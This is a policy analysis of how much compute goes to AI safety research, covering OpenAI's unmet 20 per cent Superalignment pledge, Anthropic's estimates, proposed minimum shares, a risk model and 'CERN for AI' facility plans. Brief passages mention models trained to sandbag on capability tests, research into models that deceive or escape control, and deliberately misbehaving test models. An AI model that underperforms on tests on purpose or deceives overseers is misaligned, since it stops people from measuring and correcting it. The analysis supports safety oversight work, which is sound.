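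The owner of a telescope rarely has anything to lose from what astronomers discover with it, but an AI company could lose customers or have to delay a release if researchers find that its model deceives people. NAIRR lets applicants who request only government-funded resources ask to keep their proposals hidden from its private partners. A researcher who needs a company's model cannot use this protection and has to tell the company about the planned test. The Alignment Project has a weaker form of the same problem because OpenAI supplies about a fifth of its money, although AISI runs the selection.

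In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported. Evaluators inside a company could examine a model before its release and ask engineers for things that outsiders seldom get, such as copies of the model saved during training. But they would depend on the company's continued goodwill, while a researcher who has downloaded an open-weight model needs nothing more from its maker. The value of the pledges will depend largely on who appoints the evaluators, whether they can inspect a model's internals and run their own experiments, and whether they can publish results the company dislikes.

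## Safety compute inside AI companies

At AI companies, executives decide how much compute safety research gets, rather than committees of scientists. The best-known attempt to fix safety research's share of compute in advance is a pledge OpenAI made in 2023.

### OpenAI's 20 per cent

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team led by Jan Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The team was to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" and aimed to solve the core technical difficulties within those four years.

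OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team, which had about 25 members, less than a year later. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and the company moved the remaining members to other work. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reported that six people familiar with the team all said it never received anything close to 20 per cent. OpenAI's researchers could request extra chips, known as flex compute, for projects that came up between the quarterly budget meetings. According to these people, executives routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.

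The team still published some work, including experiments on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. But one source said the shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

Kahn's anonymous sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting compute began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the team had been short of chips from the start. The sources also said that only Sutskever had enough influence to secure compute for the team. If so, the team's compute depended on his standing in the company, regardless of what the company had promised.

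OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked Leike in a public reply and wrote that OpenAI had to "keep elevating" its safety work as models became more powerful. They put more weight on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. Kahn does not report that they mentioned the 20 per cent. The four years end in July 2027, and OpenAI does not appear to have published how much compute it has given to the problem.

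### An unclear promise

OpenAI's wording left the size of its pledge unclear. Read literally, the pledge was for a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which is a fixed amount. The South China Morning Post's paraphrase suggests a fifth of all compute secured over the four years. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of capacity in July 2023 and doubled it every year, reaching 1,600 by July 2027. Alignment research could then use at most 20 units, or just over 1 per cent, on the literal reading, and 320 on the newspaper's.

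OpenAI also set no schedule. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether it would get 20 per cent each year, 5 per cent each year, or 1 or 2 per cent at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. Under the last arrangement, OpenAI could have refused every request in 2024 and still claimed to be keeping its promise.

It is also unclear whose work counted. OpenAI promised the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment and expected "many teams to contribute", so it might have counted compute that other teams used, which Kahn's sources may have known little about. Work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT should not have counted, because OpenAI described the superintelligence effort as additional to it. A yearly account of the base, the hours used and the projects would have settled most of these questions.

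Nobody outside the company's management seems to have had the right to enforce the pledge. The executives who turned down the team's requests were also responsible for the company's other research and its products. The US Department of Energy can shrink INCITE's share of a supercomputer too, but the share is public, and anyone can compare it with the hours INCITE awards.

### Anthropic's estimate for one week

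In the newest measurement, from September 2026, Anthropic estimated that safety had received 6 per cent of its compute for AI research and development (R&D) during a sample week in July, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Safety's estimated share of compute for AI-driven R&D was 12 per cent. If AI-driven work is part of the larger total, safety's share of the remaining R&D compute must have been below 6 per cent.

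Gan notes that the 6 per cent figure is based on best-effort labels. Anthropic sorted its own work into safety and other research, apparently without an outside check. A company that wants to look responsible has a reason to label doubtful cases as safety, though Anthropic gains little from publishing such a low figure.

The 6 per cent also leaves out the compute that serves customers. The best source on that compute is the registration statement that Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October 2026, before selling shares. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* breaks down the $8.95 billion that the company spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year. At most 27 per cent went to serving paying customers and at most about 7 per cent to free access, which leaves at least 66 per cent for training, research and the company's own use of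 its models. If all of that 66 per cent counted as R&D and the July week was typical, safety received about 4 per cent of all compute, worth roughly $360 million in six months. That would be about ten times the fund of the Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers.

One week may not be typical. Suppose a company's research normally uses 100 units of compute, including 6 for safety. If a large training run adds 50 units for a week, safety's share falls to 4 per cent even though safety researchers still use the same amount. A sample taken during a large safety experiment would overstate safety's usual share.

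Measuring safety effort as a share of research compute also leaves out some of what a company gives up for safety. Software that monitors a model for dangerous behaviour while customers use it presumably runs on customer compute, so it isn't counted. Delays aren't counted either. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that Anthropic postponed training a powerful model over security concerns. That delay may have cost the company more than many safety experiments. However, the blogger thezvi found in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company played down its willingness to bear real costs for safety when addressing investors.

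AI companies may need new bookkeeping to produce better figures for safety compute. The draft registration statement that Reuters reviewed gave no amount for safety research. Gan quotes Anthropic as saying it plans and assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Tom's Hardware adds that Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and customers.

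### Proposals for a minimum share

Economic theory gives one reason not to let companies decide what share of their compute goes to safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies an AI model to competing businesses. A safer model saves those businesses money, but the supplier recovers only part of the saving through its fees, so it may invest less in safety than would be best for the industry. The analysis covers everyday failures such as bad advice, not catastrophes. The shortfall would probably be larger for catastrophes, because most of the people harmed would not be customers and could not reward the company for preventing them. Tsoy also finds that a legal minimum for safety raises investment, but that a very strict one could drive the supplier out of the market.

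In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called in *Science* for companies to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use, as Gan recounts. That is more than five times Anthropic's 6 per cent, but the two figures are not quite comparable because budgets include salaries and ethical use covers more than safety research.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a more detailed proposal, which a group of forecasters drafted in about a week in the summer of 2026 and describe as tentative. Under one of its options, US companies would have to use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research that they publish. Compute donated to safety nonprofits would also count towards the 25 per cent. At most 5 per cent would remain for capability research, so safety would receive at least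 five sixths of the compute that did not serve customers. The forecasters chose these high figures because they want to slow the development of stronger models as well as support safety research.

Under the proposal, the safety minimum would start at about 5 per cent, so that little would be lost if companies misused all of it, and would rise once the rules worked. If the estimate of 4 per cent for Anthropic is roughly right, the company would need to devote only slightly more compute to safety than it already does to meet the starting minimum.

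IFP, a think tank in Washington, would make the shift conditional on automated AI research crossing a risk threshold set in advance. The government would then encourage companies to move compute and staff from the risky work to serving users, building applications or making further automation safer. Companies would give up nothing before then. But safety researchers could not plan around compute that might never arrive, and someone would have to declare the threshold crossed when the companies had the most to lose.

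These shares have different bases, so a larger percentage does not always mean more compute.

| Source | Safety share | Share of what | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 20% | Compute secured by July 2023, over four years | Pledge |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2024 | at least a third | R&D budgets, including work on ethical use | Proposal |
| Anthropic, one week in July 2026 | 6% | Compute for AI R&D | Company's estimate |
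| AI Futures Project, 2026 | about 5%, later 25% | All of a company's compute | Proposal |
| Gan, 2026 | 5% | All of a company's compute | Assumption |

### Who should pay for more

Gan uses a mathematical model of one company to compare taking compute for safety research from customers with taking it from capability research. At the start, the company puts 50 per cent of its compute into capability research, 5 per cent into safety research and 45 per cent into serving customers. Over 18 months, it advances from AI that can fully automate coding to AI that surpasses top human experts at almost everything, while its compute doubles every six months. A regulator tries to minimise the chance that people lose control of AI, while limiting how much service customers lose and without delaying any advance by more than a year.

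Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S. The risk of catastrophe per month is

λ = (h + k × v) × e^(−S),

where h is the risk of having a model of the current ability in use for a month, k is the risk of each step to a stronger model, and v is the speed at which capability advances. Adding 0.69 to S halves all later risk. With a constant safety share of s per cent, knowledge grows in proportion to

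1/2 + 1/2 × √(s / 5).

At the starting safety share of 5 per cent of compute, half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, for example because the company learns from models already in use. The other half depends on dedicated compute, which has diminishing returns, so doubling the share to 10 per cent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

If the extra safety compute comes from customers' share, capability advances as before and customers get less service. The value of that service also scales with the square root of the compute it uses, so cutting customers' share from 45 to 35.2 per cent of the compute lowers the value by 11.5 per cent (√(35.2 / 45) is about 0.885). Safety's share then rises from 5 to 14.8 per cent.

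If safety compute comes from capability research's share, progress slows slightly. Halving that share delays the end of the period by only about four months, because total compute keeps growing. The delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up before the most dangerous models arrive, but it also lengthens exposure to each earlier model and postpones the point when capability research is finished and its chips become available.

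The choice depends largely on what happens to those chips. If customers can use them all at once, delay does more harm, and a modest increase in safety compute should come from customers. If customers cannot use them, capability research should contribute as well. The answer changes when customers' share of compute after the period is 63.5 per cent. If the increase is large enough, capability research should contribute in either case, because each further chip taken from customers hurts them more.

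This tipping point depends heavily on the assumptions. If the value of service grows with the fourth root of compute instead of the square root, so that extra compute soon adds little for customers, the tipping point rises to 240 per cent, and safety compute should come from capability research however much customers can use. If value grows with the three-quarters power of compute, the tipping point falls to 43 per cent, and safety compute should come from customer service in both cases.

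Gan also finds that capability research should contribute whenever it takes more than about 64 per cent of a company's compute, and argues that Anthropic probably meets this condition because at least 73 per cent of its compute goes to uses other than paying customers. Gan acknowledges that this figure includes free users and the company's own use of its models. Tom's Hardware calculates a minimum of 66 per cent without free users. If 6 per cent of that is safety work, about 62 per cent is left, slightly below Gan's threshold. Some of this remainder is internal use rather than research, but the true total may also be higher, so Anthropic's accounts do not settle who should contribute.

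### Why spend early

In Gan's model, the timing of safety research matters nearly as much as the amount. If the company gives safety a constant 14.8 per cent of its compute, taking the extra from customers, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57.7 per cent. If it instead starts with more than a third and returns to 5 per cent by the halfway point in capability, the chance falls to 51 per cent with the same loss to customers. Early research helps more because the knowledge gained reduces every later risk. It also takes less from customers, since the company has fewer chips at the start and its models are not yet as useful. OpenAI's promise could be read as leaving most of the compute to the fourth year, which would be the worst timing.

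The case for using compute on safety research early weakens if that research becomes much more productive as models improve, and it reverses if productivity rises more than about threefold over the period. Such a rise is possible because stronger models could do much of the research, and because early methods may not work on later models. The AI Futures Project argues for the first reason that time is more valuable late in the period. This argument and the case for starting early could both be right, since a company can do some safety research early and still slow down later.

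These probabilities are illustrations, not forecasts. The 75 per cent comes from a scenario that the AI Futures Project offered "for the sake of example", while stressing its uncertainty. In the same scenario, strict regulation lowers the risk to 40 per cent. Gan treats that drop as the effect of a 12-month pause and sets the productivity of safety research to match, so the model assumes that safety research is effective. The early spending plan reduces a 25 per cent risk to 14 per cent. If the danger continued after the 18 months, a constant plan of about the same size would leave the risk at 99 per cent. The comparisons between plans are more useful than the percentages, though they too depend on the assumed productivity.

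### Telling safety work from capability work

All of these proposals depend on knowing which work is safety research, and the plans of OpenAI's Superalignment team show why that is hard. The team wanted to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, but a system that could do alignment research could probably do capability research too. The team also planned to use AI to help people judge answers to difficult questions. This would make a model's mistakes easier to catch, but the same judgements could train a more capable model. The team's third aim, training models to misbehave and checking whether tests caught them, has less obvious commercial use.

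Spillover is the extent to which work labelled safety research also advances capability. Gan and the AI Futures Project both assume the same ratio for spillover without measuring it. In the versions of Gan's model with spillover, five chips used for safety research advance capability as much as one chip used for capability research. The AI Futures Project applies this ratio when it treats a 25 per cent safety share as equivalent to another 5 per cent for capability research.

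At that ratio, spillover does little to undo the benefit of safety research. If customers give up enough compute to raise safety's share from 5 to 14.5 per cent, capability advances about 2 per cent faster at any given level of ability and total compute, because

√((50 + 0.2 × 14.5) / (50 + 0.2 × 5)) = 1.02.

With spillover, the chance of catastrophe is 58.7 per cent, compared with 58.1 per cent without it. It would be far worse if the extra 9.5 points were labelled as safety compute but used entirely for capability research. Progress would then speed up by about 9 per cent (√(59.5 / 50) = 1.09), and the compute would add nothing to safety knowledge.

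Even modest spillover makes it harder to set the right share in advance. Gan tests 13 versions of how safety research might work and measures how much worse a fixed share performs than one chosen with full knowledge. If customers' loss of service is capped at 11.5 per cent, the difference is at most 0.15 percentage points without spillover, even if safety research is much less productive than expected, but it reaches 5.9 points with spillover. This is because spillover brings better models to customers sooner, so they lose less. A regulator who knew this could move more compute to safety within the same cap, while one who didn't would have to set a lower share.

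The calculation counts faster progress partly as a benefit to customers and includes rivals only as a deadline. If one company's safety research also helped its competitors build stronger models, spillover could do more harm than the calculation shows.

### What an auditor could check

Measuring a company's compute is easier than determining whether it was used for safety research. An auditor could compare the company's total capacity with its records of which jobs ran and for how long. Gan cites research suggesting that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but the same training run could serve either safety or capability research.

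The AI Futures Project would avoid most of this difficulty by having auditors check whether research was published instead of judging its purpose. A company would publish the results of everything it ran on its safety compute, and nearly all of the code. It could still do capability research there, but it would pay the full cost and its competitors would share the benefit. Auditors would see the complete records. They could approve exceptions, such as for code that revealed a model's design, but would make sure the company published any capability gains.

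A company would hesitate to use its newest models and methods in safety experiments it had to publish, so researchers might end up studying systems unlike the ones that matter most. The forecasters consider an alternative in which the research stays private. Auditors would confirm that it concerns safety and estimate how much its findings would improve the company's own models, and the required share would depend on that estimate. This keeps the research relevant but brings back the judgements that publication was meant to avoid.

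Auditors could at least test how reliable such judgements are by having two people label the same random sample of jobs without seeing each other's answers or the company's. If they often disagreed, a reported 6 per cent might be 4 or 9 under an equally reasonable reading. Lavinda's two passes over the terms of access programmes differed on matters of interpretation, and an experiment's purpose is probably no easier to judge. Recording the purpose before the experiment began would also help, because researchers could not yet know whether the result would have commercial value.

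Regular tests of the company's models would be a further check. If capability advanced much faster than the declared research compute could explain, some of the work might be mislabelled, although a better algorithm could also cause this. A company might also train its models to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project suggests keeping some tests private and giving models extra training to bring out hidden abilities.

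Auditors will need a standard to compare these measurements with. In the White House accord of September 2026, six AI and chip companies agreed to let independent auditors assess their internal controls. But as Gan points out, the accord sets no amount of compute for safety research, so even an auditor with perfect records could not find a company in breach for devoting no compute to it.

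## Proposals for a shared frontier AI facility and who would allocate its compute

Many people who want countries to develop or study advanced AI together call their plan a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states run jointly. According to GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, the AI researcher Gary Marcus first publicly suggested the idea at a summit there in 2017. CLAIRE, a network of European AI laboratories, has promoted its own version since 2018. Its *CERN for AI* calls for publicly owned and operated AI infrastructure.

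The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, has reportedly catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the label "CERN for AI". The count comes second-hand from a reply, drafted with Claude, that was posted with *A CERN for AI is a distraction*. According to the reply, the label can mean a public counterweight to commercial laboratories, a safety institute that tests models, a way to make Europe competitive in compute, or a joint project to build frontier models. BlueDot Impact's *CERN to CERN for AI mechanism mapping* notes that some proposals don't make clear whether they aim to promote safety or capability. That aim would heavily affect an alignment researcher's chances of getting compute.

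### A monopoly, two developers and a safety centre

The most radical plan would give one institution a monopoly on training the largest models. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that member states forbid anyone but MAGIC to train a model with more than a set amount of computing, and suggests a limit of 10²⁴ operations. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 20 times that much, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). Alignment researchers who wanted to train a model above the limit would have to do it at MAGIC. The limit would fall as algorithms became more efficient, so more and more experiments would need MAGIC's permission.

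Hausenloy and colleagues propose that MAGIC start with models about as capable as existing ones and build stronger ones only after proving these safe. If it couldn't prove them safe, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. They set no share of compute for safety research, but their rule could do more for safety than a fixed share, because capability research could not continue until the safety work had succeeded. However, they don't name anyone to decide when a model is safe. *Taking control* (2023) describes MAGIC as both the world's only project to build artificial general intelligence and its unified safety project, so the same managers might train the models and judge whether they are safe.

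MAGIC would select its researchers for expertise and national balance, screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest, and bind them to secrecy under threat of imprisonment. Hausenloy and colleagues mention in a footnote that it could also run a "compute bank" for remote use, but do not explain who could apply. They concede that centralising safety research might slow it down, and consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. Such a network would need a way to divide compute among the laboratories, perhaps through block allocations like those at synchrotrons.

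*Building CERN for AI*, an early 2025 plan by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), has the most detailed rules on resources. It proposes a European institution to develop trustworthy general-purpose AI. The proposed budget of €30 billion to €35 billion over three years first appeared in *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues. About €25 billion would go to data centres.

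CFG proposes that the institution commit at least 25 per cent of compute and staff spending to "foundational" programmes, because it fears that resources would otherwise drift towards quick results and applications. The institution would also have programmes for scaling up models, applying them and designing hardware, so the minimum equals the share foundational work would get if spending were split equally among the four areas.

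This floor would protect alignment research less well than it seems. Foundational programmes include tools for interpreting models, but also new architectures that reason more reliably, which an AI company could call capability research. The wording also leaves open whether the minimum applies separately to compute and staff. Suppose the institution spends €25 billion on compute and €5 billion on staff. If the minimum applies to the combined total, it is a quarter of €30 billion, or €7.5 billion. The institution could meet it by spending all the staff money and only a tenth of the compute money, €2.5 billion, on foundational work.

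Outside researchers could respond to open calls for proposals. Successful applicants would become programme directors on probation and spend three months refining and defending their plans. Approved programmes would last five to seven years, and their directors could fund partners at universities and companies. The institution's leaders would divide resources among the programmes, subject to the 25 per cent minimum. A board of national representatives would set the overall strategy but have little say in daily decisions, because governments might otherwise favour projects that helped their own industries.

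Programmes with sensitive results would take place in-house, with very limited outside collaboration. Research on how the most capable models deceive people or escape control could easily count as sensitive. Outsiders might therefore struggle to join the projects for which they most need the facility.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by an Oxford research group, proposes that mid-sized powers build frontier models together so that they depend less on the United States and China. Members could contribute money, chips, data or staff, and would receive access and licensing rights in proportion. Groups that build synchrotron beamlines get their share of beam time in much the same way. The blueprint treats responsible development as a strategic goal that would attract researchers, but it reserves no compute for safety.

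It also doesn't give a budget for the partnership. Abecassis and colleagues project that the hardware for a leading computing cluster will cost about $21 billion in 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025, but they warn that the method behind these figures has significant limitations. If the projection is roughly right, CFG's €25 billion would buy about one such cluster.

Only one of the four plans is for a centre devoted to safety. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) outlines an AI Safety Project that would recruit leading experts and give them engineers, a lot of compute and access to companies' models. The project would be a research staff working together on common problems, rather than a facility that visiting teams apply to use.

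| | MAGIC | CFG's CERN for AI | Oxford blueprint | AI Safety Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Sole developer of advanced AI | European developer of trustworthy AI | Frontier models for mid-sized powers | Safety research |
| Budget | Not stated | €30–35 billion over three years | Not stated | Not stated |
| Compute | Amount not stated | About €25 billion for data centres | Pooled from members, amount not stated | "Significant", amount not stated |
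| Share for safety | Not stated | At least 25% for foundational research | Not stated | All, by purpose |
| Who divides the compute | Not stated | The institution's leaders | Not stated | Not stated |
| Outside researchers | Possible remote use, no application route stated | Open calls, but little access to sensitive work | Possible "research partners", no application route stated | No application route stated |

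### How CERN chooses experiments

Most physicists who use CERN's particle beams work for universities and institutes elsewhere. A team submits its proposal to one of the laboratory's experiment committees, which consist largely of outside scientists. Separate committees cover the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the older accelerators that feed it, and two smaller facilities for nuclear physics. The committee examines the experiment's scientific case and feasibility, then makes a recommendation to the Research Board. The board, chaired by the Director-General, decides whether to approve the experiment.

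At ISOLDE, one of CERN's nuclear physics facilities, the committee recommends how many shifts an experiment should get, and a coordinator schedules the approved experiments. The LHC has less need to ration hours because its large detectors record collisions at the same time. Its committee spends much of its effort monitoring experiments that run for decades. Delegates from the member states sit above all the committees and approve CERN's budget and overall programme.

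CERN's users can still lose out to its next big project. In 2000, physicists at LEP, the collider that preceded the LHC, saw possible signs of the Higgs boson and asked for another year of data. CERN's management instead closed LEP to build the LHC in the same tunnel. Nobody knew then that the Higgs was too heavy for LEP to find, as the LHC later showed.

None of the four AI plans copies CERN's experiment committees. Hausenloy and colleagues cite CERN as a precedent for concentrating equipment in one place, and Abecassis and colleagues cite it for sharing costs in proportion. CFG borrows CERN's membership tiers and long financial commitments, but takes its research structure mainly from ARPA, the American defence research agency that gives programme directors wide freedom. CFG's open calls come closest to CERN's system, but they select people to lead large programmes, who then choose many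 of the projects.

CERN's legal basis might be more useful to safety researchers than its committees. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* says the binding treaty between CERN's members provided the framework for its growth. CFG prefers a Joint Undertaking, the EU legal form behind EuroHPC, partly because governments could set one up much faster than a treaty organisation. EuroHPC was running ten months after it was proposed. But a minimum share of compute for safety would be harder to cut if a treaty set it than if the institution's leaders could change it themselves.

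### Competing with safety projects or with the next model

Suppose a safety centre has 100 units of compute for the year. Alignment teams compete with one another for all 100. If the allocation committee chooses poorly, compute goes to a weaker project but is still used for safety research.

A frontier developer might plan to use 60 units of compute to train its next model, 20 for applications and 20 for safety research. If the training run needs 10 per cent more than planned, the developer has to find another 6 units. Taking them all from safety research would cut the safety pool by 30 per cent. The allocation committee could then do little more than choose which safety projects to cancel.

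Even a guaranteed share would be under pressure, because it would slow training. A training run that takes 90 days on all of a facility's chips takes about 120 days on three quarters of them. That extra month is a long delay in a field where the lead on Epoch AI's index has typically lasted about seven weeks.

Public ownership would remove some of this pressure. Abecassis and colleagues note that their partnership would have no duty to seek short-term profit for shareholders. But its members would be paying for models that strengthen their industries and armed forces, and ministers who had promised a competitive model could be as impatient as investors. CFG also expects income from licensing models and renting out spare chips. If safety teams were slow to use their quarter of the chips, managers might treat the unused ones as spare and rent them out.

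A ban on rival developers would make delays less harmful. *Taking control* argues that a worldwide cap on compute would let MAGIC do safety research without being drawn into a race. But under this monopoly, a researcher whom MAGIC rejected could not legally train a model above the cap anywhere, whereas an astronomer who fails to win time on Webb can often try another telescope.

A safety centre would have secure compute but no frontier models of its own. Ho and colleagues propose that it get access through agreements with AI companies, and they recognise that companies may refuse in order to protect their models. They suggest limiting membership and keeping information in separate compartments, and think that interpretability research may not need the newest models. A company that disliked the centre's findings could decline to renew its agreement. A facility that trained its own models would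 not have this problem, though it might also restrict access to them.

The safety centre would also need a large budget. If CFG's minimum of a quarter applied to compute and all of it went to safety, researchers would get about €6.25 billion of its planned spending on data centres, far more than a safety centre with €1 billion of computing could offer. Ho and colleagues also worry that a centre would draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they can watch new models being built and influence the work. They propose joint appointments to limit this.

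A well-funded safety centre with firm agreements on model access would probably serve alignment researchers best. A frontier developer could serve them nearly as well if an outside body could enforce the minimum share of compute. Without enforcement, that commitment could fail as OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team did.

### Should inspectors come first?

Some people who worry about AI risk think governments should set up an inspectorate before building any shared facility. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* calls for a treaty with red lines that no developer may cross, followed by a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and supports inspections. The argument assumes that AI safety lacks enforcement and political will more than it lacks research.

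The writer also expects that any politically realistic facility would be a new laboratory two or three generations behind the leading companies, unless those companies paused. If so, outside researchers who won time there would be studying outdated models. Abecassis and colleagues are more optimistic, citing DeepSeek and Mistral, which came close to the leading models while spending less. Both views are forecasts, and a facility's position would depend on how much its members kept spending after the first models.

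Belfield similarly starts with national regulation and an international agency to monitor it. An agreement would then limit imports of the most advanced chips to countries that complied. A US-led partnership would train frontier models, beginning with a pilot project. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) treats an inspectorate and a shared facility as complementary, with inspectors supervising how the facility shares its models.

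An inspectorate could help safety researchers at a shared facility by restraining the facility's rivals. If nobody could train a stronger model without approval, the facility would lose less by delaying a training run, and its managers would have less reason to take chips from safety research. But inspectors might not be able to tell whether the facility had given safety research its promised share. Belfield describes one check in which auditors send a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A late answer may mean the chip is busy with an undeclared training run, but the auditors don't learn what the chip is computing.

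The case for setting up an inspectorate first is much stronger when the alternative is a new frontier developer than when it is a safety centre. A developer would compete with the inspectorate for money and political attention, and could add another participant to the race. A safety centre could help the inspectors by improving the tests they use. Belfield thinks building the full set of institutions may take years or decades, and a safety centre could start this research while governments negotiated.

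## What carries over to a frontier AI facility

The table compares six of the systems described above with OpenAI's treatment of its Superalignment team, where executives made every decision.

| Case | Who sets the pools | Who reviews | Time to a decision | Protection for small groups | Unused time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webb, Cycle 5 | The institute, mostly in proportion to requests | Expert panels | 149 days | Separate hours for short projects | Lower-ranked proposals presumably move up |
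| ALMA | Partner regions hold fixed shares | Applicants | Annual round | Each field gets a proportional share of high ranks | Not stated |
| NSLS-II | Management, within a published policy | Outside panels | Three rounds a year | At least 50% for general users, after technical work | Partners must show need when they renew |
| INCITE | DOE | Independent panels, then facility managers | Annual round | 10% for early-career researchers | Facilities take hours back and may give them to any team |
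| COVID-19 consortium | Each owner of a machine | Scientists, then a matching committee | 1 to 2 days | Not stated | No central record of use |
| UK AI open access call | UKRI and a government department | Applicants | Under 6 weeks | Separate routes for small awards | Not stated |
| OpenAI, 2023–24 | Executives | Executives | Quarterly, with extra requests in between | 20% pledge that nobody could enforce | Not stated |

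In the first six cases, reviewers rank proposals, but someone else sets the amount of time available, and good reviewing does not protect that amount from cuts. INCITE's share of time on DOE's largest computers fell from 80 to 60 per cent while independent panels continued to rank its proposals.

Officials can also steer a compute pool by deciding what it is for. In the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity*, an independent panel judged proposals quickly, partly on how well they fit priority areas such as biosciences, materials discovery and defence. Even an independent panel can do little for alignment research if officials leave alignment off the list of priorities.

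The facilities differ most in who gains when a pool shrinks. Webb's operator gains little by moving hours from planets to galaxies, but beamline staff at a synchrotron compete with outside users for shifts. Managers at an AI facility would have an even stronger reason to take chips from safety research, because a rival might release a better model first. NSLS-II's published minimum for outside users is therefore a better guide for a safety pool than Webb's formula.

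### Existing proposals

Nobody appears to have published a plan for scientists to allocate safety compute through peer review at a shared frontier facility, or an argument against one. Several writers have proposed something similar to one part of this idea.

Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends an independently mediated programme that would let researchers work with companies' models. This is the closest proposal to outside review of model access, but it does not cover access to chips.

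In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage sketches a "CERN for AI" that would secure its chips and data centres first, then concentrate on safety, and only then pool its members' resources to build much stronger models. Outside scientists could do interpretability research on the most advanced models through special software interfaces or on site. He does not describe how the project would choose among these scientists.

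CFG would have programme directors, rather than committees, choose the projects. An expert panel would advise each director during the three-month trial, recommend whether to approve the programme and evaluate it afterwards. CFG's reasons could be used to argue against peer review for safety compute. CFG wants bold programmes, would be satisfied if only about a tenth of them met their goals, and blames added bureaucracy for ARPA's later decline in performance. A committee that averages its members' scores might reject many such programmes. But CFG does not make this argument about safety compute specifically, and its panels' recommendations are a form of merit review.

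The AI Futures Project proposes counting compute donated to nonprofits towards a company's safety minimum, but does not say how the nonprofits should divide it. A review committee could divide it.

None of these writers proposed the allocation worked out below, which combines rules from existing facilities.

### An illustrative allocation

Suppose a shared facility has 100 million accelerator-hours a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running without a break. Safety teams request 60 million hours and capability teams request 540 million. If hours follow requests, as they largely do at Webb, safety research gets

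100 × 60 / (60 + 540) = 10 million hours.

Capability teams then double their requests, perhaps because they want to train a larger model. Safety research now gets

100 × 60 / (60 + 1,080) = 5.3 million hours,

although nobody has judged it to be less valuable. Telescopes have used this kind of rule for years. Reid (2015), in *Time Allocation Strategies*, describes how Hubble's panels received time according to "proposal pressure".

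The facility's charter could instead reserve 20 million hours for safety research. The table shows how each rule responds to the same change in requests, with hours in millions.

| Rule | Capability requests | Safety hours | Capability hours | Oversubscription, safety | Oversubscription, capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours follow requests | 540 | 10 | 90 | 6:1 | 6:1 |
| Hours follow requests | 1,080 | 5.3 | 94.7 | 11.4:1 | 11.4:1 |
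| Fixed safety pool | 540 | 20 | 80 | 3:1 | 6.75:1 |
| Fixed safety pool | 1,080 | 20 | 80 | 3:1 | 13.5:1 |

Before capability requests double, the fixed pool takes 10 million of the 90 million hours that capability teams would otherwise have. A training run that would have taken 80 days on all of their chips takes 90. Capability teams could fairly complain that some safety projects win time with weaker proposals than their own. The facility's owners would have to accept this openly when they set the size of the pool, because reviewers cannot tell from proposals how much safety research the world needs.

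The charter might divide the 20 million hours into 12 million for reviewed projects, 4 million for block allocations and 4 million for urgent work. If reviewed projects received an average of 200,000 hours, enough to run about 23 chips all year, the facility could support 60 of them. The block allocations could give eight research groups 500,000 hours each, enough for about 57 chips all year. If urgent awards were capped at 100,000 hours, enough to run 1,000 chips for about four days, the facility could make at least 40 a year.

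A charter should state the pool as a percentage. In Gan's model of an AI company, compute doubles every six months. If a shared facility grew that fast, its capacity would rise from 100 million hours a year to 400 million in twelve months, and a pool fixed at 20 million would shrink from 20 per cent of the total to 5. The percentage should apply to all the hours the chips could run. Frontier's managers appear to apply theirs only to the hours they consider allocatable. If a facility did the same and counted 70 million of its 100 million hours, safety research would get 14 million instead of 20 million.

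### If safety teams leave hours unused

Suppose safety teams are on course to leave 5 million of their 20 million hours unused. If the hours return to the safety pool, as unused hours return to their own programme at NERSC, they could support another 25 projects of average size. If the facility instead releases them to everyone in proportion to unmet requests, safety teams have 40 million hours of unmet requests and capability teams have 460 million. Safety research gets back

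5 × 40 / (40 + 460) = 0.4 million hours,

and ends the year with 15.4 million instead of 20 million.

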